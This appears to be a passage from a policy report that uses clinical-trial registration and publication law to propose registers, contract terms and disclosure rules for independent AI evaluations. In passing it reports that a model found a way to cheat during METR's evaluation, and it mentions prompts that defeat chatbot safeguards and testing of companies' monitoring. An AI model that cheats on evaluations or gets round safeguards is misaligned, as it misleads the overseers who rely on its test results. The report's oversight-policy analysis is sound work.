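The detailed rules attached to the statement were softer. Editors "may choose not to consider" an article if a sponsor had asserted control over publication, and the committee only encouraged them to read the contract. In practice, editors relied heavily on what authors told them. Kasenda's team found that when sponsors could review or reject manuscripts, most articles on those trials did not mention that right, although many of the trials began before or around the time of the new rules.

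Journals also can't act on a trial that a company withholds completely, because no editor sees it. The ICMJE tried to fix this in September 2004 with *Clinical Trial Registration*, in which 11 journals announced that they would consider a trial only if its organisers had recorded it in a public register. Organisers had to register trials that began enrolling patients after 1 July 2005 by the time the first patient enrolled, and older trials by 13 September 2005. De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues (2005) repeated the requirement in *Update on Trials Registration* two months before it took effect.

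An entry had to list the treatment and what it was being compared with, the hypothesis, the primary and secondary outcomes, who could take part, the target number of patients, the main dates, the funding source and a contact. The register had to be free to read, searchable, open to anyone who wanted to register a trial, and run by a non-profit organisation. The editors knew of only one that qualified, ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US National Library of Medicine had opened in 2000.

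The editors expected companies to object that registration would cause bureaucratic delays and show competitors their research plans. They replied that greater public confidence in research would make up for these drawbacks. They offered no measurements to support this, but they didn't need to convince the companies, because the companies had no better place to publish.

### What the 2007 law added

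The editors' rule made companies disclose that a trial existed, but they could still never publish the results. The US Congress closed much of this gap with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* summarises the Act's two main deadlines. The sponsor must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, and must post summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov within 12 months of the primary completion date, when researchers take the last measurement of the main outcome. Sponsors must post side effects as well as the main results, even if no journal accepts the paper.

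The law has large exceptions. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* lists early-stage drug trials, device feasibility studies, observational studies and studies of behavioural treatments among those the law does not cover. Sponsors can also get permission to delay posting results if regulators have not yet approved the product. Researchers and companies disagreed for a decade about which trials the law covered, until a detailed federal rule took effect in January 2017. The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each trial that breaks the rules.

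### How to find a missing study or a switched outcome

Outsiders can use a trial register to find missing results without being told about them by anyone inside a company. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre did this for the whole database in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020). They started with all 316,342 trials on the register in September 2019 and removed 294,817 that the law did not cover, 16,650 whose deadline had not arrived, and 666 with permission for a delay. For the remaining 4,209 trials, whose results were due, they checked whether and when each sponsor had submitted them.

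A reader has to compare a trial's register entry with the published paper to find a switched outcome. Suppose a company registers a trial of an antidepressant with one primary outcome, patients' scores on a depression scale after eight weeks. Two years later, its paper reports that the drug improved scores after four weeks. The reader opens the entry's history, finds the last version from before the trial began, and looks in the paper for every outcome listed there. The paper leaves out the eight-week score and reports a four-week score that the earlier version did not list. If the paper does not mention the change, the authors have switched the outcome.

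Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, did this for every trial that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. They used the trial's original protocol if it was public and the register if it was not. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper declared the change. Each of the 67 trials took between one and seven hours to check.

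The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also contained an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial that the authors had not declared as new. Of the 67 trials, 58 had at least one discrepancy. That figure makes the problem look worse than it was, since even one missing secondary outcome counted as a discrepancy. But 13 trials left out a planned primary outcome completely, which is harder to excuse.

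Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The New England Journal of Medicine and JAMA rejected every letter. The Lancet published 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days. All five journals officially endorsed the reporting standard that the papers had broken, and the editors of several had signed the ICMJE's statements. The New England Journal told the team that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report. The team could prove the discrepancies because the trials were registered, but most readers would never have heard about them.

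### Did registration change the results?

Large heart trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute provide striking evidence that registration matters. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, identified 55 such trials of drugs or dietary supplements, each costing more than $500,000 a year. They chose large trials because researchers nearly always publish them, so missing papers were unlikely to distort the results.

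| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

Kaplan and Irvin suggest that researchers in the earlier group could measure many things and present the most successful as the main result. In support of this, 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had not publicly committed to a primary outcome, almost half of these trials might have looked like successes.

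Kaplan and Irvin looked for other causes. Trials in both periods compared the treatment with a placebo about equally often, so tougher comparisons don't explain the change. Company involvement was very common in the later trials, but that would be expected to make results more favourable. However, ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add further benefit, and the institute had become more closely involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the decline.

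Another reason for caution is that 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before ClinicalTrials.gov existed, going by the start years Kaplan and Irvin list. Their organisers registered them before publishing, but cannot have done so before starting. Some may already have had an idea of the results when they wrote down their primary outcome. Registration may still have discouraged late changes, but most of these trials did not make the binding advance commitment that the 2005 rule required.

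Other comparisons are mixed. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* covers trials of drugs for psychiatric and neurological conditions. Before the 2007 law applied, 10 of 29 trials without a positive result went unpublished, and journals published another 7 with a misleading interpretation. Afterwards, none of 6 went unpublished, and 1 was misleading. This is encouraging, but six trials are very few. If the old rate of non-publication had continued, there would still have been about an 8% chance of seeing all six published:

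(19 ÷ 29)⁶ ≈ 0.08

*Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials* covers a larger sample of heart devices. Journals published 28 of the 48 trials (58%) from before the law applied and 100 of the 117 (85%) from after.

Studies disagree on whether registered trials report favourable results less often than unregistered ones. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* found favourable results in 89% of unregistered trials and 64% of registered ones. But the unregistered group had only 35 trials, and researchers who don't register may be careless in other ways. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found no such difference for new cancer drugs, where registered trials favoured the drug at least as often, possibly because companies first registered the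 trials they expected to go well.

Registration and compulsory reporting of results have probably reduced selective publication, but nobody has measured by how much. Their effect is hard to separate from that of the lawsuits, bad publicity and better medical care that came at the same time. There is much stronger evidence that outsiders can now see which results are missing.

### Late results and unused fines

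DeVito and colleagues found that sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 of the 4,209 trials (41%), and had posted them at all for 2,686 (64%). After adjustment for other differences, companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of sponsors outside industry and government, such as universities. The US government had the lowest rate of on-time reporting, at 31%. Once a trial was overdue, however, companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported.

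Compliance may have improved since then. In April the FDA (2026) estimated that 29.6% of the trials very probably covered by the law had no results on the register, compared with 36% in DeVito's count. The improvement is uncertain because the two used different methods. Delays also remain common. Kaplan (2026) found in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* that, for drugs approved between 2016 and 2024, the average time to post a study's results exceeded the one-year limit.

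FDA commissioner Marty Makary blamed companies for "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". Some surely do, but a result may also be overdue just because nobody filled in the form. Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) reports that in France, sponsors posted results within three years for 69% of private trials that ended in 2021 but only 21% of public ones, although public hospitals have less commercial reason to hide a failed drug. Tidmarsh points out in *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity* that large companies have departments for this kind of paperwork and many academic centres don't.

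A register also can't show trials that nobody entered. Medical researchers can estimate how many there are from the separate files that ethics committees keep. *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials* followed 347 trials that committees in the UK, Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved in 2016. The organisers never registered 5.8% of them, and 20.5% had no results available anywhere.

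The FDA has hardly used its powers. DeVito's team counted 1,523 trials with no results, so fines of $10,000 a day for each would have totaled about $15 million a day. But The Center Square reported in April 2026 that the FDA had sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, and had not fined anyone. A July copy of the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement list also showed no fines. By then, the maximum fine had risen with inflation to $14,724 a day, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*.

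The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the FDA to publish its preliminary warnings and start fining sponsors. The agency agreed to publish the warnings but refused to impose fines, citing its discretion, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. The FDA has since relied mostly on reminders, including messages sent to more than 2,200 companies and researchers on 30 March 2026. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reported two more noncompliance letters in October.

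Public pressure alone seems to achieve little. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) describes a campaign aimed at 39 sponsors with many overdue trials. Their compliance rose by an average of 2.17% in about three months, and some might have improved without the campaign. Sponsors do better when the FDA requires a particular study. RAPS's *Study* reports that companies completed the required follow-up studies for nearly nine in ten drugs approved on that condition, and published most of the results.

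### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Medical registration works as well as it does because the FDA receives the trial data anyway, in the files that Turner's team used. AI regulators usually receive nothing comparable and may not know that an evaluation took place, so nobody could check an AI register for missing entries the way researchers used ethics committee files. A voluntary AI register would therefore give only a minimum for the number of unpublished studies.

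AI studies also change more while they are under way. A drug trial follows a protocol for months or years, but an evaluator may discover early on that a model has found a way to cheat. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on whether cheating counted as success. If METR had registered in advance how it would count cheating, readers would have known which estimate to treat as the main result. But registration should not have prevented METR from reporting the other estimate or investigating the cheating.

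The medical rules already let researchers change a planned outcome measure if they declare and explain the change. An AI evaluator could do the same with dated amendments, and could label unplanned findings as unplanned. For mainly exploratory work, such as attacking a company's monitoring systems, the evaluator could register only the target, the time available and the date of the report.

The speed of AI releases is a bigger obstacle. METR published its reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max about three months apart. If a model is a company's latest for 90 days, a 60-day delay in publication uses up two-thirds of that time, compared with less than 2% for a drug that stays on sale for ten years. The one-year limit in the American law would be too long for most AI evaluations, because the company might have replaced the model several times by then. An AI register would need a deadline tied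 to the model's release or set a few weeks after the tests end.

The registration form would also have to be short. METR had ten business days to run its own tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, and few evaluators on that schedule would register if it took a week of staff time.

AI research is easier to check than medicine in one respect, because outsiders can repeat many tests on a released model in days, without recruiting patients. If an evaluator reported only the questions on which a model did well, another researcher could run the rest. Such checks are possible only while the company still offers the same version of the model, and they can't help with unreleased models, internal systems or users' conversations. Registration would therefore add the most where a company controls access, and much less for work on public models.

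Limiting a register to that kind of study would also keep it manageable. AI companies test their models constantly during training, and an entry for every test would make the important ones hard to find. An outside study normally begins with an agreement, and the date it is signed is as clear a starting point as the date a trial enrols its first patient. Leaving out companies' private tests would be a serious gap, however, because a company can run many tests and tell the public about only a few. Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks for Mythos 5.1, which would give a company many results to choose from.

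| | Drug trials | AI studies |
|---|---|---|
| Independent list of studies | Regulators' and ethics committees' files | Usually none |
| Plan | Mostly fixed before the start | Often changes during testing |
| Useful life of a finding | Years | Sometimes months |
| Repeating the study | Slow and expensive | Often quick for released models, impossible for outsiders without access |

Companies would probably object that an entry reveals an unreleased model to their competitors. The ICMJE rejected a similar argument from drug companies, but the objection is stronger here because an AI company's lead may last only months. Sealing the entry would answer most of this objection. The evaluator would deposit an unalterable entry at the start of the evaluation, and the register would publish it when the company released the model or after a fixed period, whichever came first. The fixed period is necessary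 because a company might cancel the model after a bad result.

### What an entry could contain

For example, the university team could register the hypothetical study of a chatbot company's logs on 10 January, before receiving any data.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Parties | The university team and the chatbot company |
| Access and money | Logs of real conversations with the current model, no payment |
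| Company's rights | 30 days to comment, and redaction of users' details and the company's own secrets |
| Main question | In what share of conversations with more than 50 messages does the chatbot give dangerous advice? |
| Method | Two doctors rate a random sample without seeing each other's ratings |
| Planned publication | 31 March |
| Changes | None so far |
| Outcome | Under way |

If all goes well, the team publishes on 31 March, reports the 12% figure and links to the entry. A reader can then check that the main question was about long conversations from the beginning and that the paper didn't need the company's approval.

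Suppose instead the company cuts off the logs on 20 February, before the team has finished counting. The team changes the outcome to "ended by the company, 20 February". Readers still don't learn how often the chatbot gave dangerous advice, but a journalist can ask why the study ended. The company may have a good reason, such as a data leak, so the entry should have room for both sides to explain. If nobody updates the entry, it becomes overdue on 1 April, and anyone can find it with the method DeVito's team used.

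The company might also use its comments to change the emphasis. Suppose that long conversations make up 5% of the total, and that the chatbot gives dangerous advice in 12% of those and 0.3% of the others. Across all conversations the rate is

0.05 × 12% + 0.95 × 0.3% ≈ 0.9%

The team agrees to lead with "dangerous advice in fewer than 1% of conversations" and leaves out the 12%. The claim is accurate, and someone who read only the paper would have no reason to doubt it. A reader who also looked up the entry would see that the team had planned to report on long conversations and would ask for the missing number.

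An entry would also end silent exits if evaluators registered each company before its part of the study began. Some companies might then decline to take part, which was one of METR's reasons for allowing silent exits in its pilot. As a compromise, the register could show that a participant had withdrawn but not name it. Readers of a comparison would then at least know that it was incomplete.

A register would do much less about redactions. METR's assessment of Anthropic's progress was public, including its purpose and main conclusions. An earlier register entry might have shown which measurements METR had planned to use, and would have recorded that Anthropic dropped the check on how it divided its computing power. But readers still would not have seen the evidence that Anthropic removed.

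### Rules that AI research already has

Machine learning researchers have tried registration on a small scale. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, hosted a workshop called *The pre-registration experiment*, where reviewers judged proposals before the experiments began. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) proposed questions that language-processing researchers could answer in advance. Both were mainly meant to stop researchers from adjusting hypotheses to fit results, and neither dealt with companies' control over publication.

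Researchers can already make sealed entries, too. The Open Science Framework, a free service run by a non-profit organisation, lets researchers in any field deposit a dated plan and keep it private for up to four years. An AI evaluator could use it now if its contract allowed. But evaluators have not agreed to register every study, so a reader can't tell whether a missing entry is significant.

The exit clause that Charnock and colleagues discuss is similar to a register, because readers would still learn that a blocked assessment had taken place. A register would tell them at the start, before the company knows whether it likes the results, rather than at the end.

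Reporting standards address a different problem, that some reports leave out too much for anyone to judge them. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for how developers' published model reports describe tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Developers who follow it explain what each test measures, how they ran it and how the result affected their decisions. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts, some from AI companies, and supplied a three-page template.

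STREAM could help a reader notice that a report gives a score but not the version of the model or the number of attempts. It can't help with a report that is never published. Voluntary standards may also be broken, as COMPare found at five journals that had all endorsed the standard their papers broke. STREAM would probably work best with a register, which would give readers something to compare the finished report with.

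The AI conference NeurIPS requires accepted papers to declare funding for the work and related financial interests. Authors leave this declaration out of the anonymous version that reviewers read, so it can inform readers but not the decision to accept the paper. The conference also has a checklist on matters such as limitations, data and computing power. In 2025, neither the checklist nor the declaration covered whether a company could review, delay or block the paper. An academic who took no money but needed a company's approval to publish could therefore truthfully declare no funding without mentioning the approval.

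One extra question would fix that: "Did anyone other than the authors have the right to review or prevent publication, and did they ask for changes?" Authors could answer it in a minute. A conference would find it much harder to adopt a rule as strict as the ICMJE's, because companies usually vet their own employees' papers. Refusing all work that a company could have blocked would exclude a large share of the most cited research in the field. A conference could apply the strict rule only to academics and outside evaluators, but many papers have both company employees and outside researchers as authors.

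### Who could enforce a register

Conferences and journals have less power over AI companies than medical journals have over drug companies, because AI companies don't need a journal article to sell a chatbot. METR publishes its assessments on its own website, developers publish system cards on theirs, and researchers can post papers online without an editor's permission. A rule at NeurIPS would affect academics who need publications for their careers, but it wouldn't cover most of the evaluations in which companies have had approval or redaction rights.

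For those, the nearest equivalent to a leading medical journal is a respected evaluator. A company that invites METR or SecureBio to test its model wants, among other things, a report that people will believe. If the leading evaluators all refused to start an assessment without registering it, a company that wanted a report from one of them would have to accept. The AI Evaluator Forum, which has already published shared conditions for embedded evaluators, would be an obvious place to agree on this. As in 2001, acting together matters because one evaluator acting alone could lose the work to another.

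This might still fail because a company could hire a consulting firm with little reputation in AI safety and call its assessment independent, whereas no company could create a substitute for The Lancet. The rule's success would then depend on whether customers, journalists and officials learned to discount assessments without a registry entry.

Universities could enforce registration for academic work more easily. Their contract offices see research agreements before anyone signs them, and many already refuse to give companies approval rights over publication. They could also refuse to sign until the researcher had registered the study, which would cover many projects like those in OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange. The signed agreements would provide the independent list of studies that AI research lacks, and someone could compare them with the register, as researchers have compared ethics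 committees' files with ClinicalTrials.gov. Under ICMJE rules from January 2026, research agreements should also expressly give authors access to the data.

Foundations and government funders could require a registry entry before they paid for an evaluation, and could withhold the last payment until the results were made public. This might work better than fines, because a funder can stop paying without starting a legal case. It would not affect evaluations that the companies pay for themselves.

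Governments could make registration a legal duty, but the American experience suggests that they would also have to check compliance and sometimes penalize violators. The 2007 law provided for large fines and a public database, but 12 years later sponsors were still posting fewer than half of the results on time.

Evaluators could start a voluntary register without waiting for any of this, but their contracts may stop them. The wording in OpenAI's published excerpts makes the contract's own terms confidential, so an evaluator bound by it would need OpenAI's permission to fill in the register's field for the company's review rights.

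## Contract terms, disclosure and law that could protect findings

Evaluators can most easily get permission to publish before they sign a contract, while the company still wants their help and nobody knows what the study will find. If they ask after finding something unwelcome, they depend on the company's goodwill.

### A contract that protects a finding

Most of the terms a researcher needs already exist somewhere. Facebook's research agreement has a deadline, SecureBio bars companies from redacting bad results, and one of Iowa State University's sample clauses lets researchers publish if the sponsor doesn't object in time. In its September open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum also asked for full editorial control for evaluators, narrower non-disclosure agreements and protection from retaliatory lawsuits. A contract that combined these ideas could read like this:

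1. The researchers will send the company a draft. The company then has 30 days to comment and to list anything it wants removed. A revised draft does not restart the 30 days.
2. The company may demand the removal only of secrets that it identified as secret when it supplied them, details that could identify a user, and instructions that would help someone cause serious harm. A finding about harm, or about the company's control over its model, is never a secret, even if the researchers calculated it from the company's data.
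3. The researchers will hold back the details of an unfixed security flaw for up to 60 more days.
4. If the company does not reply in time, the researchers may publish.
5. If the two sides disagree about a removal, a neutral reviewer named in this contract will decide within ten days. If the reviewer misses that deadline, the researchers may publish.
6. The researchers may disclose the terms of this contract, the kind of material they removed, and the fact that a company left the study. They may publish whatever they had found by then.
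7. The company will not sue, stop payments or cut off access because of a publication that follows these rules. Access will continue for at least six months after publication.

Suppose the university team in the invented case signs this contract. On 1 March it sends the company a draft that includes the finding that the chatbot gives dangerous advice in 12% of long conversations. On 25 March the company asks the team to change "dangerous" to "unhelpful", delete a quotation that mentions a user's home town, withhold a prompt that defeats the chatbot's safeguards, and delete the 12% figure because it came from confidential logs.

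The team refuses the first request, which is only a comment, and accepts the second. It holds back the prompt until the company fixes the flaw or until 30 May, whichever comes first. On 31 March the two sides send their dispute about the 12% figure to the reviewer, who has until 10 April to decide. The reviewer applies the second term and sides with the team, which publishes on 10 April with the figure in the paper. If the contract had protected "confidential information" without that term's last sentence, the reviewer might well have sided with the company.

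Companies would also resist that sentence more than any other. It works well for a rate of bad advice, from which a rival could learn almost nothing about how to build a chatbot. It works less well for METR's estimate of Anthropic's algorithmic progress, which bears on how well people can control AI development but would also interest every competitor. A reviewer could reasonably decide that case either way. The contract is therefore better suited to studies of products already in use than to studies of how a company trains its next model.

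Both the company and the researchers' employer have to agree to such terms. The employer should also promise to defend its researchers in court, because even a clear right to publish is of little use to someone who can't afford a legal dispute. Betty Dong withdrew her paper after the university's lawyers told her she would have to defend herself without its help.

Even a company that signed the contract would have ways around it:

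| Term | Right it limits | How a company could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed review period | Delay | Supply the data so late that the draft is late too |
| Closed list of grounds | Redaction | Label everything it supplies as secret |
| Silence counts as consent | Delay and approval | Send a vague objection on the last day |
| Neutral reviewer | Redaction and approval | Insist on a reviewer who hopes for its business |
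| No silent exit | Silent exit | Drop out during negotiations, before signing |
| No loss of access for publishing | None of the five, but it limits retaliation | Decline to sign another contract |

Researchers can block some of these routes with better drafting, such as by requiring a reason for each objection or choosing the reviewer from a list that a university association maintains. The last route is harder to block. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, makes the same criticism of the evaluators' own standard, which he thinks cannot stop a company from using future access to influence a current evaluation. A contract covering a company's next three or four models would postpone the problem, because the evaluator could publish a harsh report on the first without losing access to the second. But the problem would return as the contract neared its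 end, since both sides would know the end date.

An academic negotiating alone probably could not get most of these terms. Facebook told the Princeton team that its agreement was not negotiable. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor, and the same reasoning applies to universities. If twenty universities used the same contract, a company that disliked the seventh term would have to persuade all twenty to drop it.

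### Redaction summaries, checklists and assurance levels

A researcher who can't remove a restriction may still be able to tell readers about it. METR adopted this approach in its principles for working with AI companies, published on 14 October 2026. Under those principles, METR could tell readers in November about Anthropic's redactions and how much its findings depended on them.

Anthropic's earlier, stricter terms let it veto the review that Jurkovic and colleagues published on 20 October. The reviewers had started work before Anthropic announced its new arrangements for evaluators, and they expected different terms in future. About two weeks later, METR published two more reports that Anthropic could redact but not veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) described this power as a right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings,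 but METR told readers in a notice that it covered any non-public information.

METR's principles bind only METR and have no effect unless a company accepts them, but any researcher could copy the redaction summary. Two or three sentences at the top of a paper would be enough to state what rights the company had, whether it used them, and whether the conclusions rest on anything readers can't see. A summary makes a redaction visible but doesn't limit any of the five rights.

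California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish certain safety information. A developer may redact its own documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must describe the character of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The Act does not require a similar explanation when a company redacts an outside evaluator's report.

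A redaction summary is an incomplete safeguard because the evaluator has to judge which redactions are worth mentioning, as METR did in its four-company pilot, and some are hard to describe without revealing the secret. The summary also appears only if the report is published, so a company that can block the report can block the summary too. An evaluator therefore needs the right to announce that an assessment took place as well as the right to describe what was removed from the report.

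A summary nearly makes up for the restriction when a company has removed only a supporting detail, because readers can still check the rest of the argument. If the company has removed the main evidence, the summary serves only as a warning. Readers of METR's November report know to be careful about its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but they don't know whether the missing evidence would have raised or lowered their own estimate.

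People also handle warnings badly. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Volunteers guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the guess was too high. Those advisers exaggerated more when the volunteers knew about the incentive, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. METR has no comparable incentive to exaggerate, so its summaries are unlikely to make it less careful. But its readers, like the volunteers, may struggle to judge how much to discount what they read.

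Cotra argues that AI safety evaluators cannot yet check a company against an agreed standard, as financial auditors can. Readers of a financial audit rarely see the invoices, and a warning about missing evidence might matter less in AI safety if a similar standard existed. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could verify or reject. An evaluator's conclusion therefore depends heavily on personal judgement, and other scientists need the evidence to question it.

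The AI Evaluator Forum's standard and checklist, AEF-1, covers conflicts of interest, which redaction summaries do not. It was published in December 2025, according to the *Governance* page of Transluce, a non-profit evaluator that founded and chairs the Forum. Early users included METR, SecureBio and Transluce. Its questions include whether the company exercised organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor. These questions do not limit a company's rights over the text, but they help readers judge whether an evaluator had other reasons to be lenient.

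Bak-Coleman found several gaps in the checklist. The employment question covers only people who hold both jobs at once, so it leaves out someone who left the company last month or is considering an offer. METR could therefore answer "No" in its November assessment even though a team member had discussed a job with Anthropic. METR disclosed those discussions elsewhere in the report, but someone who relied on the checklist would have missed them.

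Another of Bak-Coleman's examples is Tom Cunningham, the economist who criticised OpenAI's approach to research when he left the company in 2025. He joined METR and contributed to its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist does not mention his recent job at OpenAI. His criticism suggests that he was unlikely to be lenient, but readers should still have been told about the job. The journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months, and AEF-1 could easily add a similar period.

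Ties to competitors are a harder problem. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, an AI research company, in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its four embedded assessors. If Anthropic still owns a stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not disqualify Goodfire. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the rules of two American heart associations, which let an expert with ties to a competing drug's maker join a discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. AI has fewer experts to choose from, so disclosure may be the most that evaluators can manage for now.

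*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposes a way to tell readers how far to trust an audit. Its four AI Assurance Levels depend on how much an auditor has seen and how much it has taken on trust:

- Level 1 is the best of current practice, and the paper recommends it as the baseline for all the most capable AI.
- Level 2 involves more private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a look at the company as a whole. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
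- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived it in any way that mattered.

The paper also proposes that an audit's conclusions lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true, for example after a major change to a model. This would discourage a company from advertising an old reassuring report.

The four levels measure what the auditor saw, which may be very different from what the public sees. METR had deep access to Anthropic but had to leave out most of its best evidence. A high level on the cover could make such a report look more open than it is. A company could also hold an approval right over an audit at any level. Readers would need a summary of the redactions beside the level.

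### Money at arm's length and reports in confidence

An evaluator that depends on a company's money has another reason to avoid upsetting it. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum arranging the first contributions. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would both fund and accredit evaluators, because companies now choose their own evaluators.

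A voluntary fund would need the companies' agreement, but a legislature could force them to pay a levy. Neither arrangement would limit any of the five rights. Companies could also undermine the fund's purpose by influencing who runs it, and the Frontier Model Forum is an industry body. The fund would be much more useful if it assigned evaluators to companies, so that a company couldn't reward a friendly evaluator with more work.

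METR operates without the companies' money. Its funding comes from donations, a small contract with the European AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI), and the UK AI Security Institute. Donations are an imperfect solution because, as Bak-Coleman points out, AEF-1 does not require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies. Governments also put pressure on researchers they fund. But money wasn't the main constraint on METR. Anthropic paid nothing for the November assessment and still controlled the evidence, so a common fund would not have changed the redactions.

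Confidential reporting would better address the problem of redactions. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors publish a summarised or redacted report but give the full version to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. The AI Evaluator Forum also wants evaluators to be able to speak to boards without the company filtering what they say. The company could still redact the public report to keep material from rivals, but a regulator that received the full version could read the redacted evidence and act on it.

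Byrne (2026) wanted this kind of access for the British committee when he asked for a confidential copy of the evidence that White (2026) had refused to hand over. House of Commons committees can formally demand documents, but they have few practical ways to punish a company that refuses, especially one based abroad.

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand any information it needs to check whether the developer of a general-purpose model is obeying the law, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that refuse. An evaluator's full report could fall under such a demand. The developer's contract with the evaluator would not be a valid reason to withhold it, though the Commission would have to keep the developer's secrets.

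California requires less. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. The company writes the summary, so it could play down a finding there as well as in public. The Act does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A company that blocked an alarming report might therefore break the law if it then announced that outsiders had found nothing, but probably not if it just kept quiet.

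### Safe harbours for outside testers

Under a safe harbour, good-faith testers who have signed no special agreement would be protected from account bans and lawsuits. More researchers could then work without the contracts that create the five review rights, though the safe harbour would not limit the rights themselves.

Either the companies or a legislature would have to grant testers a safe harbour. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that both do so, but only for testers who follow established good practice, so that careless ones remain liable for harm they cause. A company could evade a voluntary safe harbour by defining good faith narrowly, or by letting an automated system suspend a tester's account and taking months to answer the appeal.

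An exemption from one statute does little for researchers if a company can still block their access. Researchers asked the US government for an exemption from the copyright rule against breaking digital locks so that they could test AI models for bias and other harms. The government refused in October 2024, largely because it concluded that the companies' terms and account bans, rather than the copyright rule, were causing the problem.

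Researchers don't need a safe harbour from account bans if they have their own copy of the model. METR lists 15 model evaluation reports since March 2023. The three that involved no company all covered Chinese models that anyone can download, from DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen series. Neither developer could delay those reports or cut off METR's access. But a downloaded model comes without the company's internal records or users' conversations, and the strongest American models can't be downloaded.

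The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) contains the nearest thing to a working safe harbour. It is a set of voluntary commitments that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models must normally use independent outside evaluators before release. After release, they must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the model, including its chain of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards.

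Under the Code, a developer may not retaliate, legally or technically, against these post-release evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find, as long as they follow certain rules, such as not misusing users' data and following the company's procedure for reporting flaws. That procedure may not delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of a finding, except in unusual cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

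A company could still avoid much of this. It chooses the evaluators, using criteria it has published. It can skip outside evaluation if it shows that a model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* is a workshop report on who should count as qualified and independent. If the requirements are very strict, more companies will be able to skip outside evaluation because they can't find a qualified evaluator.

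The anti-retaliation promise covers evaluators who receive access after release, so it may not help someone who tests an unreleased model under a separate contract. Developers must include outside evaluators' reports when they report on a model to the AI Office, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. The Code therefore leaves non-disclosure agreements in force for these reports, where overriding them would be most useful.

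### Which laws override a non-disclosure agreement

Several laws protect people who break a confidentiality promise to report wrongdoing. Most of them protect reports to officials and not publication:

| Law | Whom it protects | Where they can take the information | Effect on a non-disclosure agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's 2025 frontier AI Act | Developers' employees who work on the most serious safety risks | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company | Overrides it |
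| US securities rules | Anyone reporting a possible securities violation | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Overrides it |
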